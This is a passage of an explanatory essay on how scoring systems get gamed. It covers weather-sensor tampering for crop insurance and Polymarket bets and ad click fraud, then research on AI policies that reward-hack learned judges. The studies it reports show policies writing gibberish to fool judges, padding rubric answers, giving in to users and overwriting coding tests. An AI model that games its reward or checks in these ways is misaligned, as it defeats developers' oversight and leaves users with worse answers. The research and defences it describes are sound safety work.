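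Ryan used Google's classification, so the figures cover only what Google caught. A rate near zero on YouTube might mean that fraud is rare where most people are logged in, or that the filters miss it. The high rates on partner sites fit Tuzhilin's finding that abuse is concentrated where an outside publisher shares the revenue.

Google now says an independent auditor checks its filtering every year for accreditation by the Media Rating Council, an industry body. This is close to the outside check that Tuzhilin suggested, although advertisers learn from the accreditation only that the process meets a standard, not how much fraud gets through. An advertiser can also ask Google to investigate clicks from the past 60 days.

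The language models that Bjorke described may be good at recognising sites that exist only to carry ads. They would help less against a scheme like Methbot, whose operators claimed that its ads were appearing on well-known publishers' sites, because there would be nothing wrong with the real sites for a model to detect.

AI agents that browse for real people make the definition of invalid traffic harder to apply. Google defines it as traffic without genuine interest in the advertiser's business, and gives clicks by automated software as an example. An agent looking for a hotel room on a traveller's behalf is automated software, but the traveller's interest is real. The agent may also click far more than a person would. If a person clicks on four hotel ads before booking and an agent clicks on 40, each of the agent's clicks is worth a tenth as much to the hotels, even though nobody has cheated.

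Shopping agents could also weaken filters that learn from purchases. Amazon's model treats a click that leads to a purchase as human. If agents start making purchases, its training data will label some robotic behaviour as human, and fraudulent robots that behave like shopping agents may become harder to reject.

### Comparing the defences

The court files show that keeping a detection rule secret did not stop people from learning from its verdicts. Methbot's leader could test his traffic against a detection firm's filter, and 3ve's operators could look up which computers the firms had flagged. Smith noticed that songs with too many plays disappeared. Google's refusal to confirm individual verdicts therefore makes sense.

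Delaying payment works even if nobody understands how the fraud was done, as long as somebody detects it before the money is paid out. Google may withhold a suspect publisher's earnings and refund advertisers, often for the previous month as well as the current one. Fraud often grows until somebody stops it, so the last two months can account for much of the money even in a scheme that ran for 27 months, as Methbot did. If the $56,000 day was typical of Methbot's last two months, holding back 60 days of payments would have kept about $3.4 million from its operators, nearly half of what advertisers paid in total.

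Honest publishers wait longer for their money, and those that Google wrongly expels may lose income from real visitors. Expelled publishers can appeal, but Tuzhilin found that Google rarely reinstated them. This could mean that its decisions were accurate or that it was reluctant to admit mistakes.

Paying for sales instead of clicks makes cheating more expensive, since a bot can click for almost nothing but usually has to spend money to buy something. But it also raises the reward for each success. If one click in 50 leads to a sale, an advertiser who pays $1 a click could pay $50 a sale for the same total. A cheat could then profit by buying anything that costs less than $50, or by buying something more expensive and returning it. Paying for actions short of a purchase is easier to exploit, and Google warns that people and bots submit forms with false contact details.

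Payment by results also gives the advertiser a reason to cheat, because a publisher usually depends on the advertiser to report the sale. According to Tuzhilin, many advertisers in 2006 chose not to share sales data with Google. Some analysts at the time expected payment for actions to replace payment for clicks, but Tuzhilin saw no strong evidence for this.

Verified seller lists help buyers avoid fake web pages. Under a standard called ads.txt, a publisher posts a public list of the companies allowed to sell its advertising space, and a buyer can reject offers from anyone else. This addresses Methbot's and 3ve's trick of selling space in the name of well-known publishers. But the list has no information about visitors, so it doesn't help detect robots that visit a genuine site.

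Prosecution can reach people who would simply move to another network or distributor, but it is slow. Zhukov was arrested four years after Methbot began, and Smith was charged about seven years after he started. Repaying the proceeds only cancels the gain, so any deterrent has to come from prison and the chance of being caught. That chance may look small to a would-be fraudster, since Smith's conviction was, according to Cooke, the first in the US for streaming fraud. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk in it.

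## Investigations: weather readings that trigger insurance payouts and bets

Tampering with a weather station is easier to investigate than click fraud because it can leave physical evidence, while a fake click leaves only log entries. To fake a drought, someone has to drive to a rain gauge and block it, and a technician may later find the object they used, such as a cake pan. Most of the scorers are fixed formulas, and the reading alone decides who gets paid.

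### A contract that pays by the millimetre

Take a made-up parametric insurance contract on the rain that falls at one station in April and May. The trigger is 100 mm. Below that, the insurer pays $20 for each missing millimetre, up to a cap of $1,200. For any reading *R* below 100 mm,

payout = the smaller of $20 × (100 − *R*) and $1,200.

A reading of 75 mm pays $500, and a reading of 40 mm or less pays the full $1,200.

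The farm may be some distance from the gauge. If a storm soaks the gauge but misses the farm, the station might record 105 mm while the farm gets 60 mm, and the farmer loses much of the crop but receives no payout. If the storm hits only the farm, the farmer has a good crop and still receives a payout. Insurers call this gap between the index and the actual loss "basis risk".

Ordinary crop insurance gives farmers a reason to exaggerate a loss or neglect a struggling crop, because a worse harvest means a bigger claim. Neither would raise the payout under the rainfall contract, because its formula doesn't include the harvest. A farmer who saves half the crop in a drought still gets the same payout.

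The remaining way to cheat is to change the reading. If the gauge would otherwise show 100 mm, covering it with a cake pan during a single 25 mm storm adds $500 to the farmer's payout. Everyone else with the same contract gains the same amount, so if there are 1,000 such contracts, total payouts rise by $500,000.

### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

The US government subsidises this kind of insurance for farmers who grow grass and other forage. The Colorado Sun (2024) explains that the government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. The farmer picks two months and a trigger, such as 80% of the usual rainfall. A policy that could pay $2,000 costs about $200, and the government covers roughly half of that. The farmer's share isn't due until the end of the season, so it can come out of the payout.

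Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who raised cattle near Springfield, Colorado, pleaded guilty to cheating this programme. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, they and their helpers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports at least 16 damaged stations in Colorado and Kansas. By one account, the scheme began when Jagers heard local talk about a bird that had got into a gauge and lowered its readings.

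National Weather Service meteorologists saw storms cross the area on radar while the gauges below recorded no rain, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair reports about plugged funnels and baking pans. Jennifer Stark, who ran the service's Pueblo office, told The Colorado Sun it had not occurred to the staff that people were responsible. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees crop insurance, noticed that payouts in the ranchers' county were far above their historical average. Its investigators contacted the weather service in early 2017, and by combining their records the two agencies were able to explain the missing rain.

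If that date is right, officials were suspicious before most of the money was paid. The bank deposits listed by AgWeb total about $75,000 in February 2017 and nearly $3.1 million between 23 and 28 June. A rule withholding payments while a gauge had an unexplained fault might have prevented most of the loss.

Jagers received six months in prison and Esch received two. Together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. The $6.6 million total is a little over twice the $3.13 million in false claims that prosecutors identified. Leaving prison aside, a scheme with those gains and penalties would lose money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above about 47%.

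The fraud may have cost the programme much more than the ranchers received. AgWeb reports that Colorado farmers claimed $8.52 million in 2017 based on suspicious readings. Some of that may reflect a real shortage of rain, and some probably went to neighbours who did not know about the tampering.

The rainfall policies began in 2007, but it is unclear how soon the fraud followed. Mark Fox, a farmhand who damaged gauges for Esch, told the government that it went back to at least 2010, which would mean it started within about three years. His account is weak evidence because he was blackmailing Esch at the time and hoped for a whistleblower's reward. Legal time limits kept prosecutors from pursuing the earlier years.

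Neither the prosecutors nor AgWeb mention any change to the gauges or the contracts afterwards.

### Weather stations in Maharashtra and Rajasthan

Farmers who insure against too much rain have the opposite reason to tamper. Deccan Herald reported that an automatic weather station in Ahmednagar, a district of the Indian state of Maharashtra, recorded medium to heavy rain from 28 August to 2 September, although its other measurements did not fit with rain. Officials concluded that somebody had tampered with the gauge to trigger a crop insurance payout for excess rainfall, and the police opened a case. In 2019 there were three similar reports from Jalgaon, where people placed blocks of ice on instruments to lower the recorded temperature.

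The state's agriculture department responded with a plan to install nearly 2,092 cameras at its stations. A camera might deter someone from tampering with a station using a block of ice, but it can't show whether the data was changed after it left the station.

In Churu, a district of Rajasthan, farmers and an insurer disputed weather readings after a poor harvest in 2012. Down To Earth reports that the insurer, ICICI Lombard, refused to pay because a private weather company's data showed normal temperature and humidity. But the company's stations stored their readings for 24 hours, and farmers had been copying them down. Their copies didn't match the insurer's data. The state government then consulted the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, whose data matched the farmers' copies, and the insurer paid 2.5 billion rupees.

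A farmers' leader called the insurer's data "fudged". The suspicion is understandable, because false normal readings would have saved the insurer a great deal of money. But nobody investigated why the two versions differed, and it could also have been a simple error. The insurer later switched to another weather company, Skymet, whose stations displayed only the current reading, so the farmers no longer had the kind of record that had won them their payout.

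### A temperature spike at a Paris airport

People don't need to own a farm to bet on the weather. Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, let traders bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The result depended on one sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, ran at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

On the late afternoon of 15 April 2026, the sensor recorded 18.8°C, and the temperature began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data reported in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar spike of about 4°C had occurred on the evening of 6 April. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* dates the second spike to 19 April, but the station data show it on the 15th. Polymarket changed stations on 19 April, which may explain the confusion.

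One trader bet $119 on the 15 April contract and made a $21,398 profit, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That payout implied a chance of about one in 180. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes another trader who won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 that the temperature would reach 21°C on 6 April. Bets on the two days' contracts totalled about $1.4 million, and each contract had more than double the usual volume.

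No neighbouring station recorded the spikes. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather data for insurance policies, was among those who reported them to Météo-France. He told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough to produce such a reading. People online suggested a hair dryer, but nobody has confirmed this. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a police complaint about tampering, citing physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data.

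Polymarket has replaced the compromised sensor with one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The new contracts still depend on a single device, so they have the same underlying weakness. Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the bets.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the ANJ, France's gambling regulator. The ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July and complained that the site did not verify its users' identities. It says only that the weather sensors "may have been hacked", so the hacking is suspected but not confirmed.

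### Averaging the reading over time

The Paris contract was especially easy to attack because it paid on the day's maximum temperature, which a few minutes of heat can determine. A 5°C error lasting half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1°C.

Polymarket has tried averaging on a different contract, one that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the period ends to push the price across its starting level. Traders seem to have started doing this almost immediately. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. As soon as the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow in the final ten seconds jumped by about 50%. Part of the resulting price movement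 reversed within another ten seconds, whereas news about Bitcoin would normally have a more lasting effect.

From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds had only a sixth of the effect. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 accounts as likely manipulators. Those accounts made $7.4 million during suspicious periods in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

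That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Dai and colleagues picked accounts that had made money in the suspicious periods. Some would have done worse later anyway, and a manipulator could have opened a new account. Other evidence avoids this problem. Late pushes against the side that was ahead made upsets more likely before the switch, but not after it. The defence worked for at least 79 days, with no sign that traders had started spreading their pushes over the full minute.

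Averaging works for Bitcoin prices because a trader has to spend more money to move the price for longer. The rainfall contracts in Colorado already used two-month totals, but the ranchers went back to the gauges before more storms. A gauge filled with silicone needs no further tampering until a technician finds it.

### Yield estimates from satellites and models

Satellites are much harder to tamper with than rain gauges. India's national crop insurance scheme traditionally relied on crop-cutting experiments, in which officials harvest and weigh the crop from sample plots. According to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Farmers Benefitted Under PMFBY* (2025), estimates based on satellite data and models have had to count for 30% of the yield assessment for rice and wheat since the 2023 monsoon season, and for soybeans since 2024.

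Suppose the true yield is 2,700 kg per hectare, the model estimates it correctly, and somebody reports 2,000 kg from the sample plots. The combined figure is then

0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 2,700 = 2,210 kg.

The false report lowers the official yield by 490 kg instead of 700 kg, so most of the gain from cheating remains. The difference between the two numbers may be more useful than the combined figure if it prompts someone to recheck the plots. The ministry says disputes between states and insurers over yield data have delayed claims in the past, and a third estimate could help settle them.

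The ministry is expanding the network of weather stations to about five times its size, and their data also feed the yield estimates, so someone who tampers with a station could still affect the model's output. The ministry gives no figures for how far the estimates miss actual yields, so it is hard to judge whether 30% is too much weight or too little.

Some livestock insurance in East Africa uses a fixed formula to pay herders when satellite images show that pasture is less green than usual for the season. The formula uses readings from a whole district, so one herder can't manipulate the result. Payouts can still fail to match herders' losses, a problem called basis risk, because some green plants are useless as fodder and disease can kill animals even when pasture is good.

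A learned scorer can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with the sensor or the data. Landowners can earn carbon credits for storing carbon in soil, and models can estimate the amount from the light the soil reflects. Most of these models give higher estimates for drier soil, so a landowner could earn more credits by drying the site before the measurement. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, using eight models and 37,280 measurements of European soils. Methods that combined the models' estimates without accounting for drying credited up to 57% too much carbon. The simulation is evidence of what a landowner could gain, not of anyone having done this.

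### Sensors that respond differently

Song and colleagues show when using several sensors can expose this kind of manipulation. They write the reading of sensor *i* as

*Y*ᵢ = *θ* + *α*ᵢ*s* + noise,

where *θ* is the true amount of carbon, *s* is how much the owner has dried the soil, and *α*ᵢ is how strongly the sensor responds to drying.

Suppose the soil contains 20 g of carbon per kg and *s* is 2. Ignoring noise, two sensors with a sensitivity of 1 will both read 22, just as they would if the soil contained 22 g and *s* were 0. A hundred more sensors with the same sensitivity would also read 22. But a sensor with a sensitivity of 3 will read 26. The difference between 26 and 22 is twice *s*, so *s* must be 2, and subtracting its effect from either reading gives the true value of 20.

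The correction makes the estimate less precise when the landowner is honest. If the two sensors have equal and independent noise, the typical error is about 2.2 times that of a plain average, because the correction magnifies small differences between the readings. In Song and colleagues' test, the corrected estimate was nearly unbiased and about one-seventh as sensitive to drying. They acknowledge that it was less accurate on honest sites, had only modest power to detect manipulation, and had not been validated on the same soils measured both wet and dry. The designer also has to know how each sensor responds to a particular trick, so a new trick could still work.

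In the weather cases too, people checked the suspect readings against other measurements, but the formulas that set the payments did not include these checks. Covering a rain gauge does not affect radar, so radar still showed the Colorado storms. In Paris, humidity at the airport station fell abruptly during the second temperature spike, but relative humidity normally falls when air gets warmer, so this alone could not rule out real warm air. The neighbouring stations were better evidence because a heat source at the airport would not have affected them.

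Adding more gauges of the same type gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose the index for a square is the plain average of four gauges, and rainfall is exactly normal. Completely blocking one gauge lowers the average to 75% of normal, which is below an 80% trigger. The median would be unaffected by one blocked gauge, but blocking two would lower it to 50%. The Colorado group of four people reached at least 16 stations.

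Insuring areas instead of individual farms discourages farmers from neglecting their crops. If a payout depends on the average yield of 500 equal farms, a farmer who lets an entire crop fail lowers that average by only 0.2%, too little to make neglect profitable. But a farmer who alone suffers hail damage also gets almost nothing. This possible mismatch between losses and payouts is called basis risk. Falsifying the official figure also becomes more valuable, because one false number triggers payouts to everyone in the area, and none of them has a financial reason to report it.

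Insurers have a reason to check for yield figures that are too low, and India now lets them witness the crop cutting. Farmers have a reason to check for figures that are too high, but they would need access to the original records, as the farmers in Churu had until the insurer changed weather companies.

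## Training experiments: AI models rewarded by learned judges

If developers train an AI model against a learned judge that gives high scores to some worthless answers, training will make the model more likely to write such answers, even if nobody intends it. The Colorado ranchers, by contrast, had to work out for themselves how to beat a rain gauge. Most of the scorers in these experiments are neural networks, and their scores set the reward directly.

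### One training step

Suppose a policy is learning to solve maths problems. It writes eight answers to one problem, and the judge compares each with the known solution and scores it 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the eight scores. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write such an answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

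Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a formula for groups of eight. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
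| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the judge mistakenly accepts a worthless eighth answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and each honest attempt gets −0.35. On an easier problem, where five honest answers are right and two are wrong, the same mistake makes the worthless answer one of six accepted answers, and its advantage is only 0.54. The judge's error pushes the policy more than four times as hard on the hard problem, where it also pushes the policy away from honest attempts. If the judge had rejected all eight answers to the hard problem, their scores would have been equal and the problem would have had no effect.

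Lyu and colleagues used 32 problems per step, and the model being trained wrote eight answers to each, or 256 per step. A run of 300 steps produced 76,800 answers, each with its own verdict. The man who used 30 SIM cards to defeat a Kenyan lender collected far fewer verdicts over months.

### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers measured what happens when this kind of optimisation goes on for a long time. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer that the large model scored higher was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure true quality.

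The small models' scores kept rising. True quality rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

The researchers plotted quality against the policy's drift, meaning how far its answers had moved from those of the original model. They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers, and wrote *d* for its square root. The simplest way to optimise is to have the policy write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality was then

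*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above, the formula was *d*(α − β log *d*). The researchers fit the first formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

With larger reward models, "true quality" improved more before it declined. More training data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy peaked at almost the same drift as a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring about more capable policies. But the largest policy had 6 billion parameters, and "true quality" was another model's score.

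The 2022 experiments left the role of data rather unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Here *K* is the permitted drift, *M* is the number of comparisons behind the judge, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* describes how often a given answer is relevant to a new question. Once *K* passes the second quantity, more drift cannot raise the limit. If *p* is one half, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. The researchers tested the effect of the amount of data, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula predicts that quality stops rising, but does not by itself explain why quality fell in the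 2022 experiments.

More recent experiments often use a general language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in such a judge to see when the model being trained began to exploit it. Each answer got an ordinary grade, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a particular feature, such as self-praise or a certain format. They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks.

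Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, between step 68 and step 478. After that, the total score kept rising while the ordinary grade stalled or fell. A policy that earned a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical test, below both the model before training (42.8) and a policy trained without the bonus (47.4).

The policy tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already contained it. Hacking began at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs where the feature was slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and at steps 460 and 478 where it was clearly less common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers it appears in. This is consistent with the general point that a policy can only learn from answers it writes, though six runs are limited evidence.

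### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues used seven existing judges, without planting biases in them, and tried to predict which of the judges' flaws a policy would exploit first. They began with 14 kinds of worthless answer that other researchers had found some judges accept, ranging from stray symbols to bare assertions that the answer is correct. They measured each judge's false-positive rate for each kind, which is how often it accepted such answers on 471 maths problems.

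A flaw matters only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never did. Only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary responses fell into any of the 14 categories. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies.

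They then calculated each flaw's exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per step at the start of training:

exposure = 256 × how often the policy produces the answer × the judge's false-positive rate for it.

In one run, the policy wrote one kind of worthless answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, giving an exposure of about 3.3. The policy wrote another kind only 0.59% of the time, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems, giving an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first kind at step 60, although anyone who had tested only the judge would have expected trouble from the second.

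The researchers did 36 main runs, including three controls without planted answers. They counted a flaw as exploited once worthless answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of the 12, and the flaw whose answers the policy produced most often came first in two.

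Each exploited flaw had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset. That range is narrow enough to make the timing roughly predictable, since doubling the exposure about halves the number of steps to onset. The researchers' fitted formula predicts about 67 steps for a flaw with an exposure of 4, or a little over an hour at the average speed of the main runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the policy exploited nothing, even though some flaws had an exposure as high as 9.4. Early in training, an undeserved reward was worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Exploiting a flaw also has to earn more reward than the policy's other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a worthless answer half the time. On hard problems, where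 the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, the worthless answer does better than average. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the same answer does worse than average, so training discourages it. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that developers had built it from was correct on only 93.3%, and the policy exploited that model in one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted one kind of worthless answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Ordinary answers rarely include this kind, so a test on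 them is unlikely to reveal the weakness. E-rater similarly graded honest essays accurately but nonsense badly.

Because the researchers planted worthless answers in the fine-tuning data, these experiments are better evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first than of how often reward hacking happens. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers later planted only two kinds of worthless answer, totaling 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure still identified the first flaw in all six runs. Larger policies might also find flaws outside the 14 categories, and nobody would have calculated an exposure for those.

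Policies can find such flaws without planted examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against the same fine-tuned judge. After about 450 iterations, the judge's score rose sharply while an independent grader's score fell. The policy had begun to submit single symbols and long stretches of gibberish.

### Blocking a flaw by rule

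The obvious response to an exploit is to add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four further runs. In two, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same flaw as it had without the rule. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. At the average speed of the main runs, 20 steps take about 20 minutes.

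Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted kind of answer on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so the policy gained little by writing the predicted kind.

A second flaw can also displace the first without any rule. This happened in several runs, always with a flaw that the judge accepted more often than the first. Once worthless answers with the first flaw fill most of a group, their acceptance rate becomes the average that other answers have to beat. Answers with a rarer flaw that the judge accepts more often then have a positive advantage, provided that the policy still writes them occasionally. In one run the policy had already stopped writing them, and the first flaw stayed in place.

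A rule sometimes works better. In the training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, and its judge began accepting wrong results. The developers added a general check on the style of the messages and reported no more reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The check covered a broad class of odd messages, whereas each of Lyu and colleagues' rules blocked one kind of answer and left 13 others available. But the account of the fix is brief and omits the number and length of the follow-up runs.

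### Judges with few false positives

A judge that accepts almost no worthless answers gives the policy little to exploit. The best evidence for this defence comes from judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Lyu and colleagues tested one that accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger judge of the same type. The judge's scores stayed within 0.004 of the independent grader's throughout training, and the policy's results on a hard maths competition were still rising at the end.

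Hacking did not reappear in another form in those runs. But all of them used maths problems with a reference answer, where there is little dispute about what is correct.

Open-ended questions leave much more. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge and a strong one, then had three leading models check the results. On ordinary answers, the weak judge wrongly gave credit on about 10% of all rubric items in medicine and 20% in science. The strong judge did so on about 5% in both. (These are shares of all items, so they understate the share of bad items that each judge accepted.)

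With the weak judge, training mostly taught the policy to collect undeserved credit. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items that had just started earning the policy credit. In medicine, the three checking models unanimously rejected the credit for 39% of these items at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

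The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the policy could also exploit the rubric. The checking models compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% for being correct or leaving something out, so the policy could raise its score by adding material, much as students can by padding their essays.

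This is clearly hacking too, but it exploits gaps in the rubric, so even a perfect judge could not remove it. Training with the strong judge did at least halve the loss of quality in medicine. The checking models may miss some of the same problems as the judges they check, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that these models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

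### Retraining the judge

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a training run that collapsed. The model being trained came to answer with a few generic words that contained no solution, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept accepting them. The researchers found that several leading language models made the same kind of mistake when used as judges. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several of its verdicts, did not reliably help.

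They therefore trained new judges on the 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. The new judges almost never accepted the ten worthless answers used as a test, none of which had appeared in the added examples. On the set of questions with the worst results, the acceptance rate was 2.9% for the smaller judge and 5.1% for the larger one. Agreement with human graders stayed high.

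By Lyu and colleagues' measure, even a 5.1% false-positive rate is not very dangerous. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 led to hacking in their main runs, and at 5.1% a policy would have to write that worthless answer about 15% of the time to reach that level. But Zhao and colleagues report only fixed tests of the new judges on known kinds of answer, with no new training run against them, so it is unknown whether a policy would have found another way to fool them.

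Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did run that kind of test in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrated. They then retrained the reward model on those answers and trained a new policy against it. The table compares this method with other defences for a policy with 8 billion parameters. The first measure is how often the policy abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, and the second is how often it games the tests for a coding task.

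| Training method | Gives in to the user | Games coding tests | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| No defence | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Penalty on drift | 53.8% | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Retraining removed a little less than half of the test gaming that training had added. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. That is plausible and fits what happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked single flaws. But the table contains only final rates, so the remaining gaming could come from old exploits that survived the retraining, new ones, or both.

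### An auditor inside the reward model

The last row of the table shows the method that Beigi and colleagues propose. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognise the exploits that the Hacker finds. Its input is the reward model's internal activity rather than the answer itself. This activity differs between good answers and exploits even when the final scores are the same. The Hacker gets a higher reward for answers that get past the Auditor, and the Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest attempts.

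While the real policy trains, the Auditor estimates the probability that each answer is genuine, and the program multiplies the reward by a power of that probability. In a test on high-scoring answers, the average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With a power of 2, a genuine answer at 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward and an exploit at 0.21 keeps about 4%, so genuine answers can earn more reward on average even if the Auditor is sometimes wrong.

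This removed nearly three quarters of the added test gaming and reduced helpfulness very little. The policy still gamed 18.4% of coding tasks, almost five times the rate before training. The Auditor is also less independent than an ordinary audit, because its evidence comes from the reward model whose scores it checks, and it stops learning before the real policy starts training. Beigi and colleagues argue that practice against the Hacker prepares it for a policy that is not trying to evade it. In a long enough run, the policy might still find answers that fool both the reward model and the Auditor, and the published rates do not rule this out.

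An Auditor is also less useful outside the area it was trained on. One trained only on the tendency to give in to users reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%. Exploits seem to carry over to other areas quite well. A Hacker trained only on gaming code tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it was never rewarded for this.

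### Checkable rewards and protected tests

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a learned judge. Huang and colleagues found that when three popular rule-based checkers for maths accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, usually because the policy had written the answer in an unexpected form. The rejection rate was higher with stronger models and with general science questions. Adding a small language model to reconsider the rejected answers raised the policy's average test score from 55.0 to 57.3, without signs of hacking. When the researchers fine-tuned this second judge to be more accurate, the policy fooled it into accepting wrong answers after 450 iterations.

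A checkable reward also needs a checker that the model being trained cannot alter. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding problems and deliberately let them overwrite the tests. A model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by replacing the tests with ones its code would pass. Replacing the tests goes beyond input tampering because it changes the scorer itself.

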